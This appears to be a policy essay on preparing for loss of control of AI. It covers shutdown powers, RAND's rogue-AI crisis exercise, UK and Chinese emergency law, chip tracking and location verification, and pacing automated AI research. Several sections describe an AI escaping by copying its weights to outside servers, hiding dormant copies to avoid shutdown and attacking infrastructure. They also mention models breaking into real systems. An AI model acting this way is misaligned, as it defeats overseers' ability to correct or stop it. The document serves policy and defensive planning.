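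A government can order a shutdown more easily if it has prepared for the side effects. Officials will hesitate to cut a network that hospitals depend on, but they will hesitate less if the hospitals have backup systems and stocks of medicine. These preparations are also useful in a flood or a war, so they are a good investment even for a government that thinks a rogue AI is unlikely.

### Copies and last resorts

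Widely used models already run in several data centres at once, as Vox points out in an article on work by RAND's Michael Vermeer. A system trying to avoid shutdown could copy itself to any servers it could reach, and responders would have to find every copy.

Responders may need to find every copy of an escaped AI system, because it could start again from a single one they miss. This quickly becomes harder as the number of copies grows. Suppose, for illustration, that responders have a 99% chance of finding any one copy and that each search is independent of the others. Their chance of finding all *n* copies is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 90% for ten copies, 37% for 100, and 1 in 23,000 for 1,000.

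In practice, searches for different copies would not be independent, because understanding one copy might let investigators find all the others that behave like it. Running a frontier model also takes many specialised chips, which limits where active copies could be hidden, but a dormant copy needs only storage.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what would remain if such a system had spread around the world and posed an imminent threat to human well-being or to the continuity of government. The paper examines three extreme measures that a country could, in principle, carry out alone and at short notice:

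- A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, from a nuclear explosion far above the ground, would damage electronics over a wide area.
- A global internet shutdown would cut the links between copies.
- Specialised "tool AI" would hunt the rogue system, or crowd it off the machines it uses.

None of the three is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), a summary of the study. All would be hard to carry out and could cause catastrophic collateral damage. The pulse would hit the power and communications that hospitals, water systems and food suppliers use. A complete internet shutdown would be particularly difficult, and copies of the AI could keep running on disconnected machines. A hunting AI would do less direct damage, but Gruetzemacher thinks it would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, giving responders a second system to worry about.

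A leader would also need to be nearly certain that the alternative was worse before accepting harm on this scale, and leaders usually reach that certainty late. The realistic chance to contain a rogue AI is in the first hours, when the measures do little harm and a mistake is easy to reverse.

### RAND's crisis exercise

RAND also simulated a late-stage crisis, with players acting as senior US national security officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour sessions, beginning in spring 2025, that used essentially the same scenario with different players. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts.

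In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading around the world and taking over factories. They had no known motive and did not communicate.

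For much of the first discussion, the players could not decide how to respond because they did not know who had attacked, and the best responses to each possible attacker were incompatible. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait, but if the attacker was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. Only a few steps made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

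The players wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything, but they had no list of which systems were vulnerable and no established way to work with the companies that make and run them. In the second turn they wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Players in one session realised that they could not trust the telephone network to coordinate any of this. In two sessions, players argued over whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous devices, which might help but might also wreck equipment needed for the response.

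Smith and colleagues drew up a list of capabilities and plans from these discussions. It includes a team that can analyse an unfamiliar AI model and trace its origin quickly, methods for targeted shutdown, secure communications, backups for finance, food and health care, and a back channel to China. In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, so work on the back channel has begun.

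Experienced participants in RAND's exercise had two hours and no real casualties to worry about, but they still could not find a plan to start from. The exercise is better evidence about the state of planning than about the likelihood of such a crisis, since RAND invented the scenario. It also does not establish that the capabilities on the list would have worked, which RAND hopes to explore in later runs.

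### National plans

American researchers had asked for such a plan before. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the federal government could detect and respond to three threats. One was a loss of control at a company that has handed much of its research to AI. In this scenario, several employees see the danger and are willing to tell the government but don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

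Their ten recommendations include a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, a dedicated response unit, regular drills, agreed triggers for putting a plan into action, and inspectors inside AI companies. The hotline would cost very little and require no new power over anyone, so it is a good place to start.

In Britain the debate has been mostly about legal powers. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, an independent think tank, argued in September 2025 that the government lacks the powers it would need in an AI crisis. Its proposal, summarised by Nathan Gevao in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, borrows from British planning for biological threats. In an emergency, officials could compel AI companies to hand over information, direct their actions, and restrict access to a model. TIME suggests that other countries with limited jurisdiction might adopt such a law.

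In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked ministers what mechanisms coordinate preparations across government for loss of control of AI. The reply, Kanishka Narayan's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites research at the AI Security Institute and a fund of up to £27 million for alignment work, but names no coordinating mechanism. Such research may make an emergency less likely, but the question was about how government would respond to one.

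Backbenchers then tried to create a shutdown power themselves. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, proposed letting a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, when an AI-related security breach poses a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. Eleven other MPs from several parties and the campaign group Control AI supported it, according to Computer Weekly. Members of the House of Lords made a similar proposal (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*).

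The British government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" in September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*). Its spokesperson told the BBC that blocking a model in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing it elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that a British switch would offer little protection against superintelligence built in America.

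They are right about a model that runs abroad. But if copies are running in a British data centre, a British order may be the quickest way to stop them, and other countries would want Britain to be able to give one.

The amendment might not have achieved even that, because it covers only AI systems that a data centre makes available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. Copies running secretly on rented servers are not available to anyone, so a company could argue that the power did not apply. A better draft would cover any AI system running in the data centre, whoever started it.

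*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October the government planned changes to legislation and new arrangements for incident response. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that a government amendment of 19 October is meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. The amendment would help provide the information the Centre for Long-Term Resilience wanted, but officials would still need the power to act during an incident.

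China already has a general emergency system that can cover AI. Its law divides every emergency into four phases: prevention, monitoring and warning, response, and recovery. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Guidelines from September 2025 apply the four phases to companies that offer generative AI, and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

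However, most of China's AI rules concern content and ordinary security, and Zhang and colleagues want more attention to catastrophe. They propose that regulators require frontier developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safety measures for each level of capability. These policies would strengthen the first two phases. The researchers compare the policies to building codes for fire resistance and say they are less interested in fire escapes, so their proposal adds little to the response.

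### A loss of control, hour by hour

In this invented scenario, a US developer uses an unreleased model for its own research, and some of the agents copy the model's weights to outside servers. Nobody has been hurt when the scenario begins.

| Hour | What happens | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitoring software raises an alarm. The engineer on duty stops the company's own machines. | Nothing, if the engineer has standing authority to stop expensive work |
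| 3 | Staff trace copies to two cloud companies, one of them in Britain, and telephone both. | An emergency contact at each company who can confirm that the call is genuine |
| 6 | One cloud company closes the account. The other wants an official order before it cuts off a paying customer. | An official with clear legal power to give that order |
| 10 | The developer's lawyers conclude that nobody is in imminent danger, so California's 24-hour deadline does not apply. | A duty to tell the federal government at once |
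| 14 | A British water company reports an intrusion. Officials suspect a hostile state. | Any reason for those officials to connect it with the developer's alarm |
| 24 | The developer goes public, and ministers want the British servers off. | A British power to shut down AI systems in a data centre |
| 30 | Investigators find signs of another copy in a third country. | A contact there with the authority to act |
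| 48 | All known copies are off, and the cloud companies want to reopen the servers. | Someone with the authority to decide that it is safe |

Until hour 14, most of the gaps are missing emergency contacts or the lack of a duty to use them. Developers and cloud companies could exchange emergency contacts within weeks, without legislation. A federal duty to report an escape within hours would need a statute, but would require nothing of a company whose models do not escape. With both in place, British officials might have known about the copies before the water company called.

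Legal power matters more from hour 6, when the second cloud company refuses. Existing US law is a poor fit, because export controls govern access by foreigners and no president has tried to close data centres under the Communications Act. In Britain, ministers can make temporary regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but would have to draft them during the crisis. Mason, in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State*, notes that the government did not use those powers even during the Covid pandemic.

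The third country is the hardest part to fix quickly. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests drafting international crisis plans now and leaving disputes over enforcement, cost and sovereignty until governments have to approve the plans. Existing bodies could prepare in the meantime. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

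### The risk of abuse

An official who can switch off a company's systems can also threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute, perhaps without having to carry it out. The Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic and the defence secretary's earlier threat against the company make this a reasonable fear.

Those cases also show that governments without a suitable power improvise, and that improvised measures have few safeguards. Britain entered the Second World War with emergency laws already written, which Mason describes as reversible by design and subject to checks by the legislature. A government that drafts emergency laws early has time to include such limits.

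Sobel's amendment includes several safeguards. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe there was a catastrophic risk, and would have to report to Parliament within seven days and seek a debate. If officials closed premises or turned systems off to enforce the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the requirements and order compensation. But the amendment sets no expiry date for a shutdown order. It also covers breaches to which AI merely "contributed", including attacks by human hackers. If a criminal gang used a chatbot in a catastrophic attack, that could therefore justify closing a data centre, even though closing it might do nothing to stop the gang.

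Elle Smith (2026) makes a similar complaint about the October plans in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She objects that a new government clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require tests, and that Parliament would have almost no time to examine it. She adds that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cites research which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases there compared with the United States. Her point about scrutiny is sound whether or not the powers are justified. Her point about delay is weaker against a shutdown power that applies only in emergencies, because in ordinary times developers would pay only for drills and equipment.

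Attackers could also target a shutdown system. Players in two of RAND's sessions raised security and civil rights concerns when discussing off switches built into networked products. Gruetzemacher's rule that a broken switch should disconnect by default protects against an AI system that disables the switch, but it also lets a human saboteur easily cause a blackout by breaking it. Separate switches at each site, which staff operate by hand after confirming the order, would be slower but much harder to attack all at once.

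It is safest to grant a narrow power first, such as letting officials order a cloud company to suspend a particular account or group of servers for 72 hours, with a judge's approval for any extension and compensation for mistakes. A false alarm would then interrupt one customer's service for three days. Closing a whole data centre could disrupt hospitals and banks unconnected to the incident, so it should require more evidence and approval from a more senior official.

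## Tracking chips so that later limits remain possible

Officials can shut down an escaped AI system, or enforce a later limit on training, only on chips they know about. If a government doesn't start tracking chips until it wants the limit, the chips may be in too many places to find. By then, developers may also have learned to train dangerous models with so few chips that the ones the government misses would be enough.

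*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose the option of imposing a limit later. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has co-written technical requirements for halting dangerous AI work, so he is hardly neutral about whether governments will need that option. But tracking chips, like buying insurance, can be worthwhile even for those who don't expect to need it. It is justified if it costs less than the chance of needing a limit multiplied by the harm of being unable to impose one.

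### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett starts from a strict ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. To enforce it, a government would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, check what they were used for and track new chips from the factory. It would also restrict research that helps developers get round the ban. Rival states would want proof that everyone was doing the same. Barnett identifies 15 developments that could make enforcement unworkable or much more costly, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

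| Group | Pathway | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments can't find the chips already sold | Difficult |
| Hardware | Governments can't track newly made chips | Difficult |
| Hardware | Operators defeat the monitoring of chips | Possible |
| Thresholds | Developers learn to train large models across many small sites | Difficult |
| Thresholds | Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that training needs | Almost impossible |
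| Thresholds | New kinds of AI need far less compute, or models become dangerous by running for longer | Almost impossible |
| Thresholds | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | The weights of such a model become public or leak | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A model that can survive and spread without human help gets out | Almost impossible |
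| Politics | Society depends on AI, or the public wants more of it | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies gain political influence | Possible |
| Politics | States refuse international checks | Possible |
| Politics | States lack credible ways to deter and punish violations | Possible |
| Politics | AI development spreads to more countries, alliances loosen, or the US and China go to war | Difficult |

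The ratings are one researcher's judgement. All three failures in the dangerous-models group are rated almost impossible to reverse, but none of the hardware failures are. If the ratings are right, chip tracking protects a part of the option that a determined government might be able to recover later, though with great difficulty. Tracking early still matters because if enough chips go missing, someone could use them to train a dangerous model, which would be almost impossible to reverse.

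### Why training is easier to restrain than inference

Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, but the trained model can run on just a few. Officials who want to prevent training can therefore concentrate on large sites, but to stop people from running a trained model they have to look almost everywhere.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because a company might be unable to prove to a rival state that it had deleted every copy. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also produces many copies, because developers spread the weights over many chips and save intermediate versions. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem.

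His plan would therefore let people keep using existing models, which he considers safe enough, and stop developers from training more dangerous ones. If a developer trained one anyway, governments would have to monitor inference as well, down to very small clusters, and he thinks that might be too hard.

This plan may already be late, depending on which models count as dangerous. Barnett includes any model that could substantially help build a directly harmful successor, even if the model itself is harmless. Given what Amodei and METR say about automated research, some of today's models may already qualify. If they do, limits on training can no longer prevent them but could still prevent their successors.

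### How long a compute threshold lasts

Gladstone acknowledged in its plan that better algorithms weaken a compute threshold over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If it falls *k*-fold a year, an *F*-fold fall takes ln *F* / ln *k* years. A thousandfold fall therefore takes about 6.3 years at the slowest rate and 1.7 years at the fastest.

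| Fall in compute needed | At 3-fold a year | At 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2.1 years | 7 months |
| 100-fold | 4.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 100,000-fold | 10.5 years | 2.8 years |

Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 GPUs to train today. If the compute needed fell a thousandfold, 100 of the same GPUs could train an equally capable model in the same time, and they would fit into a few racks in an ordinary server room. If it fell 100,000-fold, one GPU would be enough. By then, if not well before, governments could no longer control AI by controlling compute.

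The table also shows how long a threshold stays useful. If regulators set it at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model needs now, developers could legally train that model after about two years at the slow rate, or seven months at the fast one. Legislatures often take longer than that to amend a statute, so a ban should not rest on a number fixed in law, like the 10²⁶ operations in California's SB 53. An agency with the power to lower the number could keep up for longer, but it would have to regulate more and more ordinary computing. Once the compute needed had fallen a thousandfold, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to drop to 10²³, less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

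Slowing the research would keep the threshold useful for longer. If restrictions reduced the annual improvement from 3-fold to 1.5-fold, a thousandfold fall would take 17 years. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months. Governments could enforce them by keeping track of the leading researchers, who are still fairly few, and interviewing them regularly about their work. This would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and it would achieve little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

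The past rates may exaggerate the problem a little. Researchers achieved them while the compute available for experiments was growing quickly, so a limit on large training runs might also slow the discovery of better algorithms, though nobody knows by how much.

### Registers and location checks

The most basic tool is a register of where each AI chip is and who uses it. New chips are easy to register because a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced ones. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if they were smuggled and left no formal records. For now, though, large data centres hold the vast majority of AI computing power.

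The US Congress may soon create a partial register of chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the annual defence bill would require businesses to track their chips. A senior House Republican released the bill's text on 8 December, and the House could vote on it within days. The week before the release, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled his support for a set of chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

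The tracking proposal began as the Chip Security Act. A June version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms for exported data-centre chips. The department could also record each exported chip's location and current user. But the amendment exempts chips inside the United States, where most AI chips are. A government that wanted to be able to limit training later would have to record those chips too.

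To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends it a signal, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that the delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light. If the reply arrives *t* seconds after the server sends its signal, the chip is at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. For example, a reply that reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur after 4 milliseconds must come from within 600 kilometres, which rules out China. A reply after 20 milliseconds could come from 3,000 kilometres away, so the chip could be in Hong Kong.

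A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip can seem further away than it is but not closer. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which proposed combining such checks with a central register, argued that this makes the method harder to fake than GPS. GPS signals are also too weak to pass through data-centre walls. But if a smuggler extracted the secret key that proves the chip's identity, another machine near the server could answer in the chip's place.

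CSET puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, which is all that export controls require. Enforcing a limit on training would require more precision, because officials would have to know whether the chips were in a monitored data centre or in a warehouse across town.

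Inspections can fill some of that gap. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) finds that signal checks work best when physical inspections follow up on leads. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar 2026) also recommends combining methods. Signal checks reveal little while chips are in transit or storage, and a dishonest owner could use AI to fake a video inspection. In-person visits are more reliable, but they take a lot of staff, and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau is already short of money.

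Location checks are already in commercial use. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November, the company said it would require the tool at "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, based outside the United States, but it has not given a start date. The tool infers location partly from signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

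### Keeping chips and chip factories in few places

Barnett suggests that governments limit direct sales of advanced chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent compute remotely. Small companies could still use the chips, but the chips would stay in large data centres that officials can find.

A drawback of remote access is that customers can use chips they could not legally import. In November, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced a rule against this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with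 an exception for many American-owned buyers.

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published. It applies to the chips in a data centre, so Commerce does not have to argue that using them remotely is itself an export. That argument was the weak point of its June letter to Anthropic. Nvidia has nevertheless asked Congress to write the authority into law. The rule gives cloud companies a strong reason to find out who their customers are, but it does not limit what an American customer may train.

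New chips are also easier to track if few places can make them. A handful of suppliers produce the necessary high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. The defence bill includes the MATCH Act, which would press US allies to sell less chip-making equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the final version is softer than the original but would still stop the export of several important tools.

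Barnett wants governments to let chip-making equipment go only to countries likely to accept inspections later. The policy could backfire, since a country that can't buy the machines has more reason to build its own, and foreigners would find the factories using them harder to monitor. Developing those machines would probably take a long time, because new chip-making processes have historically needed decades to mature. But the policy would give China less reason to cooperate with a limit on training, which would need China's consent to work well.

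### Telling training from inference

A limit on training that still lets people use existing models requires a way to tell whether chips are training models or running them. Traffic between chips is one clue, because thousands of chips exchange updates almost constantly in a large training run, while copies of a finished model can run in small, separate groups. An operator might disguise this traffic, so any monitor has to withstand deliberate deception, perhaps by a state. Barnett says existing work has not gone beyond prototypes and demonstrations.

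A more ambitious idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Each AI chip would come with a second processor, protected against tampering, that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done or would do. Some versions would only report on the chip, while others would make it follow agreed rules. In *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss how rival states could come to trust such a device.

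The main difficulty is that whoever designs the second processor could hide a weakness in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest an open design that every side reviews in detail. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Existing commercial security chips could be a starting point, but their makers did not design them to resist governments.

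Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If a factory secretly included *n* compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 devices but only 0.1% for one. Sampling would therefore be a reasonable defence against secret large-scale training, which would require many compromised chips. It would do little to prevent the theft of a model, which might require only one compromised device.

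| Tool | Status in December 2026 | What a limit on training would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Before Congress, for exported chips | Chips inside the United States |
| Location checks | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs | Checks that owners can't switch off |
| Remote-access licences | In force | Checks on what customers train |
| Chip-equipment controls | Some in force, tighter ones before Congress | Cooperation from allied suppliers |
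| Monitors that recognise training | Prototypes | Resistance to attack by states |
| flexHEG | Proposal that could reuse existing components | A trusted design and supervised factories |

### Objections to tracking

Opponents of the Chip Security Act worry about surveillance and security. Hoefer warns in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking could create new vulnerabilities, and prefers better vetting of customers and closer oversight of resellers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the text does not allow officials to require a kill switch. A signal check also gives only a rough location and does not expose the data on the chip.

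These answers work for the current proposal but not for a later limit on training. Barnett wants new chips to work only if their location can be verified, which is close to the kill switch that supporters promise to avoid. Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, planned something similar in 2025 that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. The June text also rules out any location check that requires changes to the hardware. If Congress wanted such features later, it would have to pass a new law, and chips sold in the meantime might not have them.

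The cost to chip makers is uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million through 2031. It expects the bill's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year, but that figure covers only the duty to hand over information. It excludes the security mechanisms because they would be conditions of an export licence, which the office does not count as mandates since exporters have no right to a licence. CSET calls the cost of location checks "feasible but non-trivial".

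The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. But Foster said in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia's November announcement makes his account easier to believe. Lost sales may cost more than the technology, since honest buyers face delays too. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether foreign customers will still trust American chips with such controls built in. The June text would let the Commerce Department waive the rules if they damaged US competitiveness too much.

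Smuggling is a reason to track chips, but smugglers may be able to evade tracking. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. If those chips were powerful enough, that one deal supplied most of the 10,000 GPUs that Barnett gives as the low end for a frontier training run. Smugglers could also keep a chip offline so that it never answers a location check. Inspectors would then at least know which chip to look for, and CSET thinks location checks are useful mainly because they produce such leads and raise smugglers' costs.

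Developers might also avoid a limit by spreading a training run over many sites, each too small to be monitored. Frontier companies are still publishing research that makes this more efficient. Governments could cap the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the size at which monitoring begins, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but each of these measures would affect more people who have nothing to do with dangerous AI. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a run by a factor of 1,000, a run that now needs 1,000 sites of 100 GPUs each would need only one, with no traffic between sites to detect.

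A last objection is that the infrastructure makes a halt to AI development more likely. Barnett himself says that slowing or steering AI takes largely the same infrastructure as stopping it. Once registers and monitors exist, a halt is easier to enforce, and governments may be more tempted to impose one. Anyone who thinks governments are more likely to panic than to face a real emergency has good reason to oppose the whole programme.

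But a frightened government may use crude tools if it has no precise ones. If states can't trust the monitors, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it, which would also stop people from using harmless models. The June letter to Anthropic had a similar effect on a small scale. A legislature could reduce the risk of a hasty halt by authorising a register and leaving any limit on training to a separate vote, so that the officials who ran the register would have no power to stop anyone from training a model.

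## Slowing development and limiting AI that builds AI

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. Amodei, who in September 2026 urged governments to adopt it, describes it as making companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators confirming that they have. For example, a developer could finish a model in March and sell it in April, but might have to wait until June before using it to help design the next one. A pause would temporarily stop the training of stronger models; a 2023 open letter asked for six months. A ban would prohibit some kind of system indefinitely.

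### Why AI research gets its own limit

Testers can examine a model only once it exists, and their findings are most useful before a stronger model replaces it. Automated research could shorten the time between models. Suppose a new generation now takes four months, and each generation cuts the time needed for the next by a quarter. The intervals would then be 4, 3, 2.3, 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9 months, so six generations would take about 13 months instead of 24.

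Anthropic needed from July to September to work out why its models had broken into real systems. If a new generation had come out every month, the finding would have applied to a model two generations old. The cut of a quarter is an invented figure, and a shortage of chips could keep the intervals from shrinking this far, because a large training run takes time whether people or AI design it.

Flaws could also pass from one model to the next. A model that writes the code and chooses the data used to train its successor can shape how that successor behaves, and people who no longer follow the work closely are less likely to notice. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control.

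The word "full" matters because some AI assistance is old and harmless. Companies have for years used models to speed up the mathematics on their chips and to write code that filters data. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei puts such work at one end of a spectrum. At the other end, a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He says AI can't do that yet but may soon, and he wants the law to draw a line somewhere in between.

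### How much AI research is already automated

Anthropic says its engineers now ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. AI models write 80% of the company's code, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Tom's Hardware describes an internal test in which models try to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had made it run about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

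These figures exaggerate the effect on research. Anthropic calls lines of code a poor proxy and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain. In another of its studies, models proposed a better next step than the human researcher 64% of the time, but Anthropic had picked the 129 cases because the human's choice left room for improvement. Anthropic published no breakdown of how much recent progress came from AI assistance and how much from extra chips, data and human work.

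*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Lifland and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all now expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.

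METR's estimate is compatible with people still doing part of the research. Much of AI research consists of writing code, running experiments and fixing what breaks, and a company that does these things faster makes faster progress even if people still supply the best ideas. On this reading, today's AI speeds up research that still involves people. That is some way short of full recursive self-improvement, but it still leaves less time for checks.

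### From an open letter to a waiting period

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that the signatories wanted mechanisms to be ready but were not yet asking anyone to slow down. That made the statement easy to sign, but it did not specify what the mechanisms should be.

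Amodei went further in September and proposed a three-step plan. Companies would first let evaluators work inside them. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The steps could overlap, but the evaluators come first because nobody can trust a promise to go slowly without a way to check it.

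The follow-up, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns this into five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets them out:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine frontier models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
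3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access of an employee.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Legislation moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Amodei's suggested speed limit is a waiting period during which a developer could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. The period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

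Anthropic has begun a weaker version, which it calls an experiment. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

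### The argument for pacing

The case for slowing development begins with the claim that safety work needs time. Few people in the debate deny this, but they disagree widely about how much time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, because nobody is close to knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. An optimist could object that stronger models would do safety research faster, so delaying them would also delay that research. Rules can partly meet this objection by letting developers use a new model for safety work during the delay. But safety work is hard to separate from work on capabilities, since a better way to make models follow instructions also makes them more useful.

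Amodei also has to show that the time gained by a slowdown would be useful now. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone significantly, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The break-ins of 2026 support his argument, since they gave researchers real misconduct to analyse. The same reasoning could justify waiting, because next year's models will be more informative still, but a government can't count on a safe chance to study them. Companies also might not spend the extra time on safety unless a rule required it.

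A company that slows down needs its rivals to do the same. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many in the industry think a slowdown may be necessary, but no company can go first without falling behind. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman have since responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, though that doesn't commit them to anything. A law would solve the problem of going first, but companies could still cheat, because their own research is the activity outsiders see least.

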